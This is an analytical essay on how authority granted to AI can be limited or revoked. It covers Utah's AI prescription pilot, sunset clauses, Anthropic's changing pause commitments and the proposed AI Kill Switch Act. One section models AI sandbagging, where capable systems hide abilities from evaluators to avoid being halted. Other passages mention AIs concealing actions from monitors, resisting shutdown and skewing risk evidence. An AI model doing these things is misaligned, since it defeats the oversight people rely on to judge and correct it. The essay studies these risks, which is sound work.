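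The Board only advises the state, so the physicians who were well placed to spot a clinical problem could not end the grant. The office that could end it is also responsible for fostering innovation. In the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement of the pilot, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the department's head praised the Office for giving companies the certainty they need. Such certainty is hard to reconcile with a right to cancel for any reason, and an office that wants to attract more companies might hesitate to use that right. The Board and the Office have since set up a joint working group.

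The early results are encouraging but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a second doctor's approval also counts, but second doctors saw only the disputed cases, so their reviews could not lower the rate.

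Reviewers thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew, or about 9% of all requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That may be right for patients, but the company would want it anyway. The reviewers were all Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation. The state has also removed two drugs from the approved list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

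After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage, so most of the evidence from the first term comes from a period when a doctor checked every decision the AI made. It is weaker evidence about what the AI would do with less supervision. Errors will also be harder to find once doctors review only a sample. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals and makes one dangerous mistake each month, doctors who review every renewal can catch the mistake that month, but doctors who review a random 5% will take 20 months on average to find one, longer than the whole first term. Complaints from patients and pharmacists would probably reveal some mistakes sooner.

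The stages therefore shift both parts of the revocation condition against revocation. As doctors review less, the state learns less about the harm (H), and the AI saves more work, so the loss from giving it up (K) grows. Utah is extending the approach. In October 2026, the month Doctronic's first term ran out, the state approved three more healthcare pilots. These could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

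### How expiry has worked among humans

Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, with a mandate to preserve the existing constitution. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, treats the Roman dictatorship as the closest historical analogue to an AI that accepts correction, because a dictator could have resisted removal. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else, a community that expected him to step down, and the consequences he would face if he didn't.

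Nobody could enforce the Roman dictatorship's six-month limit against a commander whose soldiers were loyal to him personally. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, after winning a civil war.

A time limit can also fail without any show of force. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a state of emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later because every president since has renewed it. By 2024, more than 40 emergencies were in force. The president both holds the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, and renewal takes little more than a notice. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did in 2019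 when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared to fund a border wall.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It expires unless Congress extends it, so the agencies that use the power do not decide whether they keep it. Congress created the power in 2008 and has extended it repeatedly, including in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines have given critics some influence. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then extended the power for two years, to April 2026, instead of the usual five or so. But a missed deadline in 2024 would not have stopped the surveillance at once, because a court had already approved another year of it.

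Under a 1977 Texas law, most state agencies cease to exist on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue them, usually for another 12 years. A commission made up mainly of legislators reviews each agency first, and the reviewers don't work for that agency. The legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright this way and merged or transferred about 50 more. An agency whose date has passed gets a year to wind down, so the state has time to arrange for someone else to do the agency's work.

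Even in Texas, some threats to let an agency expire are not credible. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without passing a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Senate leaders had held the bill back to win concessions on unrelated measures. Nobody wanted a state without a medical licensing board, so the governor called a special session and the legislature extended the board's life. The deadline had given leverage to whoever could block the renewal, regardless of how well the board was performing.

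Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, delegated power renews by default. Article 97 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change parts of the law, such as the list of high-risk uses of AI. The grant runs for five years from August 2024, and the Commission must report on it nine months before it ends. It then renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the end. Either body can also revoke the power at any time.

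Tacit renewal suits a power that people expect to need indefinitely, since a busy or deadlocked legislature won't end it by accident. It protects less well against a slow loss of attention, because a Parliament that has stopped following the Commission's decisions will renew the power without noticing. Rost's discussion of another EU procedure suggests that a formal right to object also needs political support. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a Commission proposal on the right to strike, which was enough to force a review. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the Council would not have supported it.

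### When refusing to renew stops being credible

Growing reliance can undo a sunset clause even if the reviewers are independent and know exactly what the AI is doing. Consider a clinic group that hands its prescription renewals to an AI under a one-year grant. Ten people used to do this work. After the AI takes over, two of them leave each year and the group doesn't replace them. Hiring and training a replacement costs $80,000. The AI also saves the group $200,000 a year, which the group would lose by going back. If it refuses to renew after n years, its cost over the following year is

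K = $200,000 + 2n × $80,000.

Suppose the group finds at a renewal that the AI has begun to make errors, which it expects to cost $600,000 over the next year (H). If this happens at the first or second renewal, the group refuses. If it happens at the third, refusing would cost $680,000, so the group knowingly renews a faulty AI. The group lost the right to refuse through a series of sensible decisions not to fill empty posts, without deciding to give it up.

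| Renewal | Cost of refusing: no precautions | With a yearly rehearsal | With six staff kept in practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $360,000 | $280,000 | $360,000 |
| 2 | $520,000 | $360,000 | $520,000 |
| 3 | $680,000 | $440,000 | $520,000 |
| 4 | $840,000 | $520,000 | $520,000 |
| 5 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $520,000 |

In the rehearsal column, the group turns the AI off for a week each year and works from written procedures. The example assumes that this halves the cost of bringing in a replacement. The group can then refuse until the fourth renewal and breaks even at the fifth, so rehearsal delays the point at which it can no longer refuse. A rehearsal would also show which tasks nobody remembers how to do.

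Having six people keep up their skills works better, because the cost of refusing then stops rising at $520,000. But the group has to pay them to do some work that the AI would do more cheaply, and a finance director will question this expense every year. Keeping these staff is also not enough if the AI keeps improving. Once the AI saves the group more than $280,000 a year, refusing costs more than $600,000 even with all six still there.

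The choice of default matters when K and H are close. Suppose that acting against the default costs the group $100,000 in meetings, delay and blame. If renewal is automatic, stopping it is worthwhile only if H exceeds K by more than $100,000. With no other precautions, this is true only at the first renewal. If lapse is automatic, keeping the AI is worthwhile only if K exceeds H by more than $100,000. The faulty AI would then lose its authority at any of the first three renewals, though at the third this would leave the group $80,000 worse off than keeping it. By the fourth renewal the group would act to keep the AI anyway, much as Texas acted to keep its medical board.

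These figures cover only one year, which makes refusal seem worse than it is, because the group pays for hiring once but the errors continue. Over two years from the third renewal, keeping the faulty AI costs $1.2 million and going back costs $880,000, so a group that plans two years ahead would still refuse. Short grants may encourage people to think only as far as the next deadline, so whoever reviews the renewal should be required to count the harm after it.

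Utah starts from a better position than the clinic group. Doctronic's network includes more than 100 doctors in the state, and the first stage keeps some of them in practice by having them review every case. But the company proposed the pilot because doctors are scarce. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, and patients there could soon come to depend on the AI. In a newer group of pilots, AI systems also recommend treatments. The state's FAQ says that a company in this group has to report a severe failure within 24 hours, which suspends the AI's autonomy and restores full review by doctors. Full review can resume only if enough doctors are available at the time.

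### Permissions in software

Software permissions can expire within minutes. An AI agent usually shows that it is allowed to act by presenting an access token, a piece of data that specifies what the agent may do and until when. Some services check with the issuer each time, so a cancelled token stops working immediately, but the agent cannot work if the issuer is offline. Others check only the token's signature and end date, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If a purchasing agent places one $50,000 order a minute, a one-hour token could let through $3 million of orders after the firm cancels it. A five-minute token would limit this to $250,000.

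Short-lived tokens do less to keep humans involved than they seem to, because most programs automatically request a new token when the old one runs out. A five-minute permission can therefore last for years without anyone reconsidering it. This is tacit renewal on a much shorter cycle. Expiry works as a check only if a person approves at least some of the renewals, and few enough that they still read each one.

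In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind list features of a task that should determine how tightly to control it. One is reversibility. An agent can discard a draft email, but it cannot take back an email it has sent or a financial trade it has made, so sending and trading need stricter limits. Cancelling an agent's token stops future actions but doesn't undo past ones. A firm could let its agent draft orders under a standing permission and require a new single-use token for each large payment.

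Revocation is harder when agents delegate to other agents. If the purchasing agent has given a shipping agent a separate token, the firm can cancel the purchasing agent's token and leave the shipping agent's working. To prevent this, delegated authority has to end when the original grant does. Limiting how much authority an agent can pass on isn't enough. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain each agent may carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top spreads before anyone questions it.

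Tomašev and colleagues borrow another idea from aviation, the authority gradient, a gap in experience or status so wide that junior crew members don't speak up about mistakes. They apply it to AI agents that are reluctant to challenge an instruction. The same gradient could also affect the human who is supposed to revoke an agent's authority. A manager whose objections have usually turned out to be wrong may hesitate to cancel an agent's token when the agent is at fault.

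Revoking an AI's authority quickly does not make it easier to manage without the AI. A government that orders an emergency shutdown would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, and a capable AI might not accept revocation.

### Reauthorizing an AI that nobody can evaluate

So far the people deciding on renewal could tell whether the AI was doing well. Rost uses a thought experiment to ask what happens when they can't. A superintelligent system holds authority over one defined area, such as checking compliance with treaties, and human governments keep authority over everything else. The governments can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and they have to reauthorize it periodically. Rost assumes that the system is trying to fulfill its mandate, so the problems that follow do not come from a hostile AI.

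Rost tests the arrangement on six dimensions:

- Legitimacy: whether citizens could accept the justification for the system's authority.
- Accountability: whether the system has to explain itself, and whether anyone can penalize it.
- Corrigibility: whether humans can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: whether people can effectively contest its decisions, even if it treats them well.
- Subsidiarity: whether it acts only where lower levels of government cannot do the job.
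- Resilience: whether everything else can keep working if it fails.

Rost finds structural failures in four of them. Legitimacy fails because citizens could not follow the system's reasoning even with full access to it. Non-domination fails because people would have no effective way to stop the system from interfering in their lives, however kindly it behaved. Subsidiarity comes under constant pressure because a system that does every task better will always seem to deserve a wider mandate. Resilience suffers because a single central authority displaces the variety and redundancy that limit the damage when one institution fails. Rost thinks better institutional design could deal with the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory.

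The most important finding for sunset clauses is that the checks on a superintelligent system are not independent of each other. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor and the government can still appoint a new one. But reading a superintelligent system's explanations, questioning it and deciding whether to penalize it all require people to judge its performance for themselves. If they can't, all three checks fail at once.

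If three checks each miss an abuse 20% of the time and fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they instead rely on the same judgment, which is wrong 20% of the time, all three miss it 20% of the time. In that case, periodic votes on reauthorization add little, even if they are frequent, because the voters would be relying on the same judgment again.

This conclusion follows partly from how Rost defines a "radical" capability gap, as one where overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to keep the usual checks working. The argument is more useful for explaining which checks would fail together and why. It doesn't establish how large the gap has to be for them to fail, which probably varies by task.

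According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors in the Utah pilot agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another. That is a good result, but it leaves the agreement rate little room to show further improvement. If the AI became better than the doctors, some disagreements would be the doctors' mistakes, and the rate could fall while patients became safer. The state would then have to judge the AI by patient outcomes, which take longer to measure and are harder to trace to a single renewal.

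Some tasks remain easy to check however capable the AI becomes. Verifiability is another feature that Tomašev and colleagues list, and their example is mathematical proofs, which people can check without trusting whoever produced them. Reviewers could keep control of a grant limited to such tasks for longer than Rost's scenario suggests. But the grant would be hard to keep limited, since Rost expects steady pressure to widen the mandate of a system that performs well.

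If an AI's authority has a final end date that nobody can extend, officials can tell from the date alone that it has ended, without having to judge the AI. Rome's six-month limit was close to this, and so is Utah's cap on extensions, after which Doctronic can continue only if the state changes its rules. Officials would still need doctors who could take over the AI's work, and a reason not to change the rules.

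## Anthropic's commitment to pause at capability thresholds

A tripwire can take effect sooner than a sunset clause because it depends on an AI's capabilities rather than a date, but someone has to notice the change and respond. The best-documented attempt to bind a company this way is Anthropic's pledge to pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Between 2023 and 2026, the company made the pledge, withdrew it, announced that it had reached one of its thresholds, and then delayed its next model even though the pledge was no longer in force.

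### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea behind the pledge, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains a specific dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development until those safeguards are ready. People who think the danger is close and people who think it is decades away can both agree to this, because the second group expects it to require little more than testing.

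Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

Ideally, researchers would give such people the model and see how many succeeded, but nobody could do this safely. Researchers can instead have volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most developers therefore rely on quick tests, such as biology questions, that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these probably can't do the real task either, but a good score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, making the safeguards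 mandatory once a model gets near the tripwire.

A developer whose model crosses the tripwire may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The release safeguards pass only if a dedicated team tries to trick the model into helping and fails. A developer that can't meet these standards should not deploy or keep the model.

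Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments include "escape clauses", which would release a developer if someone who had made no such promise came close to building a more capable model. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

### From a promise to a public plan

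The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy described the safeguards for levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined.

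The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the tripwires changed after that.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes to the tripwires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Split the threshold for AI research into two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
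| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level 3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral pause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; noted that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Ruled out crossing the AI research threshold while overall progress is steady or slowing |

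Some of the early changes loosened rules that Anthropic had struggled to follow. According to its online history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), in the first year the company finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. Version 2.0 then lengthened the interval between rounds of tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had plausible reasons for these changes, including that the shorter interval forced its staff to rush, and it judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But each time, Anthropic itself decided whether the requirement it had missed was a good one.

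The commitment to pause remained in Anthropic's policy until version 3.0. Anthropic's summary of version 2.0 referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The current version, 3.4, instead presents the safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

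Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports, and outside review of some of those reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom it offers rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Outside experts must review a report if it both covers "highly capable" models, those past the AI research threshold, and has had so much removed from its public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

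Anthropic also still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

These conditions reverse the default in Karnofsky's escape clause, under which the pause applies until a reckless rival gets close. Under the current policy, any promise to delay applies only once Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, and it expects to lack enough information in many cases. A developer that doesn't know what its rivals are doing would therefore be bound by the escape clause but not by the current policy.

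### Why Anthropic changed the terms

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. It said the need to meet level 3 had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

The company gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had reached a "zone of ambiguity", where they passed most quick biology tests but nobody could show that they were dangerous. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organization, had said that security good enough to stop the most capable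 state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The policy also gives the more general reason that a pause by one developer may do little good if others carry on. Suppose releasing a model without proper safeguards would cause $8 billion of expected harm over a year, and holding it back for the year would cost its developer $3 billion. A developer that cared about everyone's losses would wait. Now suppose a rival will release an equally dangerous model in three months, and a second such model adds no further harm. Waiting then prevents only about $2 billion of harm, so even this developer would go ahead. A developer that counted only its own losses might have gone ahead in both cases, because most of the harm falls on other people. It could still cite the rival to justify its decision,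 and the rival could justify its own release the same way.

Karnofsky's primer, written before this revision, offers a defense of such changes. He described work on if-then commitments as experimenting and prototyping, and warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two. On this view, a company that could never revise its policy would either write a vague one or have to keep using bad tests.

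The objection is that a promise is not binding if its maker can rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside can block it. Karnofsky's defense justifies replacing a poor test with a better one, but it is less persuasive as a reason to remove the obligation that the test was supposed to trigger. By its own account, Anthropic removed that obligation before reaching the levels where compliance might have been impossible, so the pause was in force only while it was relatively easy to keep.

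The promise still had some force, because Anthropic gains from its reputation for caution. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits join because of its responsible practices, and that rivals become interested in a practice once a few candidates cite it as their reason for turning them down. In Telser's terms, this is a future benefit that Anthropic could lose by breaking its word. The benefit probably outweighs the expense of better filters, but Anthropic would lose far more from a long pause in a close race.

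### A threshold that was hard to measure

Even if Anthropic had been unable to change its commitment, it would have had trouble telling when the commitment applied. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like.

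Under the current policy, that threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of progress in one, so if the computing power and efficiency behind new models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would instead improve 81-fold.

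The July 2026 revision settled how the threshold applies when progress from other sources slows. If AI tools double the pace of research but progress would otherwise have slowed by half, the overall pace is unchanged and the company has not crossed the threshold, however much it depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that progress may then continue at the same pace without speeding up. But staff might find it just as hard to work without AI as they would if progress had sped up, so the pace of progress is a poor measure of whether they could take the work back.

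In August 2026, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration below the threshold, a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. The nonprofit evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. A duty to pause would have depended on a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

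Anthropic resolved the question in a filing for its stock market listing. On October 26 it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

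Counting expected progress is sensible, because by the time benchmarks show an acceleration, the research behind it is over. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a test result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. As a result, the public cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion.

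### A delay that no rule required

The original policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards. When the AI research threshold is met, version 3.4 mainly commits the company to work on security, monitoring and alignment, and to report on that work. On November 30, 2026, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that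 model for research on improving its successors.

The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic dropped its pledge because it never intended to slow down. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the company's argument in June that a pause by one developer would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going. In November, Anthropic accepted some of that disadvantage.

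But Anthropic chose when to start the delay, what to fix and how to judge whether it had fixed it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay in his essay as a precaution and wrote that no security incident had caused it. The company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It could equally have ended the delay early, and nobody outside the company would have had grounds to object. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

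### An AI that hides what it can do

A more capable AI could also interfere with tests of its capabilities. In Karnofsky's example, a poor result on the quick tests counts as reassuring, so an AI that failed them on purpose would be judged safe.

Mohseni models this kind of sandbagging. Humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell aligned ones from misaligned ones and expect to lose on average by continuing. A capable AI can show its ability and be halted, or pay a cost to hide it. Evaluators catch concealment with probability η, and continuing is worth V to the AI. Capable AIs are also rare enough that humans still let through the ones that look weak. By Proposition 6, if hiding costs less than

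(1 − η)V,

then in every equilibrium where nobody acts at random, all highly capable AIs hide their ability, whether or not they are aligned.

Suppose escaping detection is worth V = 100 to an AI, and hidden ability is detected with probability η = 0.9. The AI gets nothing if it shows its ability, while hiding it is worth 10 on average, so the AI will hide its ability if the disadvantages of doing so amount to less than 10. An aligned AI has, if anything, more reason to hide its ability, because it also values the good it could do for humans if they let it continue. Finding that an AI has hidden its ability therefore does not show that it is misaligned.

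The example is less bleak than the proposition sounds. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AIs are highly capable and all 200 hide it. If the evaluators catch 180 of them (η = 0.9), only 20 of the 820 AIs that pass are more capable than they look. Mohseni concludes that evaluation does not reveal capability, which is close to true if η is near zero but too strong if it is 0.9. The evaluators still can't tell which of the 180 are misaligned. The risk of missing a model also grows with repeated testing. If a company tests ten highly capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

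Alignment in this model means caring about how humans fare, which is different from being honest. If developers had trained an AI never to deceive them, hiding would in effect carry a large penalty for it, and the result would not apply. The result also requires that the AI expect a halt and prefer to avoid it. The AI could easily learn about the rule, since Anthropic publishes its policy, but it is much less clear whether current models care about continuing.

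There is stronger evidence that models can deliberately underperform on capability tests, as the proposition requires, than that they do so to avoid a pause. A 2025 paper by van der Weij and colleagues, which Mohseni cites, showed that people can get language models to do this. The researchers asked for the behavior, so the result doesn't show that models would choose it to avoid a pause.

An AI that wanted to sandbag would also need to recognize a test, and models do sometimes say they think they are being tested. This makes good results harder to interpret. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor, but also says more often that it is being tested, it may be safer or it may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, and the lower rate of misbehavior alone doesn't show which. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong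 hidden capabilities, but lists among its limitations that the models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Sandbagging could also affect the AI research threshold. That threshold depends on the progress of a whole company rather than on one model's test, but AI does much of the company's work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems, according to The Next Web. Anthropic recognizes that at this threshold AI systems might produce much of the research behind its risk assessments, and it recommends that developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

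### Repairing the tripwire

Mohseni recommends that humans not base the decision to halt on capability alone. One way to do this is to use triggers that an AI can't easily hide, such as the start of a large training run. Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Anthropic took a smaller step in this direction when it became difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold. It promised a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Such triggers are blunt and would delay many harmless models if they required a pause and not just a report.

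A developer could also give a capable AI less to lose by showing its ability. With good safeguards ready, humans could let an openly capable AI continue in a restricted role. This works much better if humans treat AIs they catch hiding their ability worse than open ones. Suppose that hiding lowers the AI's payoff by 2, with V = 100 and η = 0.9 as before. If humans halt every AI they catch, hiding is worth 8, so the AI does better by being open if the restricted role is worth more than 8 to it. If humans instead give the AIs they catch the same restricted role, the role has to be worth more than 80, because an AI then risks very little by trying to hide.

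Karnofsky's original commitment already has part of this structure, since a developer pauses only if its safeguards are not ready. Building safeguards early therefore shortens the pause and also weakens an AI's reason to avoid the tripwire. But Anthropic expects that it can't build the safeguards for the highest levels alone, so an AI's incentive to hide its capabilities would be strongest where a missed threshold matters most.

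Neither repair addresses the developer's control over its own terms. Outside evaluators can help, but their access depends on the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of another part of the August Risk Report, though it did not use that right. For its later study of research speed, METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had made redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. These arrangements make it more likely that someone will notice a crossed threshold, but METR can't order a pause, and under the policy the trust is only consulted on changes to the terms.

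Securities law may have done more than the policy to make Anthropic disclose that it had reached the threshold, because companies can be liable for misleading investors. But it requires a company to describe its risks, not to reduce them. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice similarly require developers to publish safety frameworks. A legal tripwire such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act would go further by letting a government act when a developer is unwilling to.

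## The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), notes that no current rule requires developers to keep a working way to intervene when a powerful model misbehaves.

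### Which companies it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

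Both thresholds could miss dangerous systems. Suppose a developer uses $150 million worth of computing to train a model, and cloud prices then fall by 30% a year. Two years later, a rival could train a model with the same amount of computing for about $74 million, and the bill would not cover that model. The revenue threshold applies only after a delay, so a new company that released its first model in February and earned $2 billion from it by December would not be bound until the following January. A company that built a very capable model and never sold access to it might not be bound at all.

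The Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In each update, the department must consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and how its developer distributes the model weights.

Open-weight models are harder to shut down because the developer cannot stop copies running on other people's computers. In an August interview quoted in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill was urgent because closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorization. But OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

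### What companies would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (the process of running a model to produce answers or actions), end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write these requirements into a rule. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would be due 90 days later, so companies might have to build these controls before they see the guidance.

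The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated responses when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company could slow a system down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. It could also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

The milder responses make the threat of revocation more believable. Suppose a model helps run payment systems, and a fault in it causes $100 million of expected harm a day. If shutting the model down would cost its users $300 million a day, the Secretary will probably leave it running. But if the fault involves only the model's ability to change software on other companies' machines, and disabling that ability costs $40 million a day, the Secretary has good reason to disable it.

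However, the department only has to consider whether to require these responses and whether they could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill also doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown or show that the switch would work against a system that resisted, so its first real test could come in an emergency.

### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, and each counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

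| Covered incident | What someone has to notice | Can an order come before serious harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | That something is blocking the shutdown | Yes |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | The deaths or losses, and the system's part in them | No |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Whatever the system is hiding | Only if the concealment fails |
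| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | That the system's goal has departed from the intended one | Yes |

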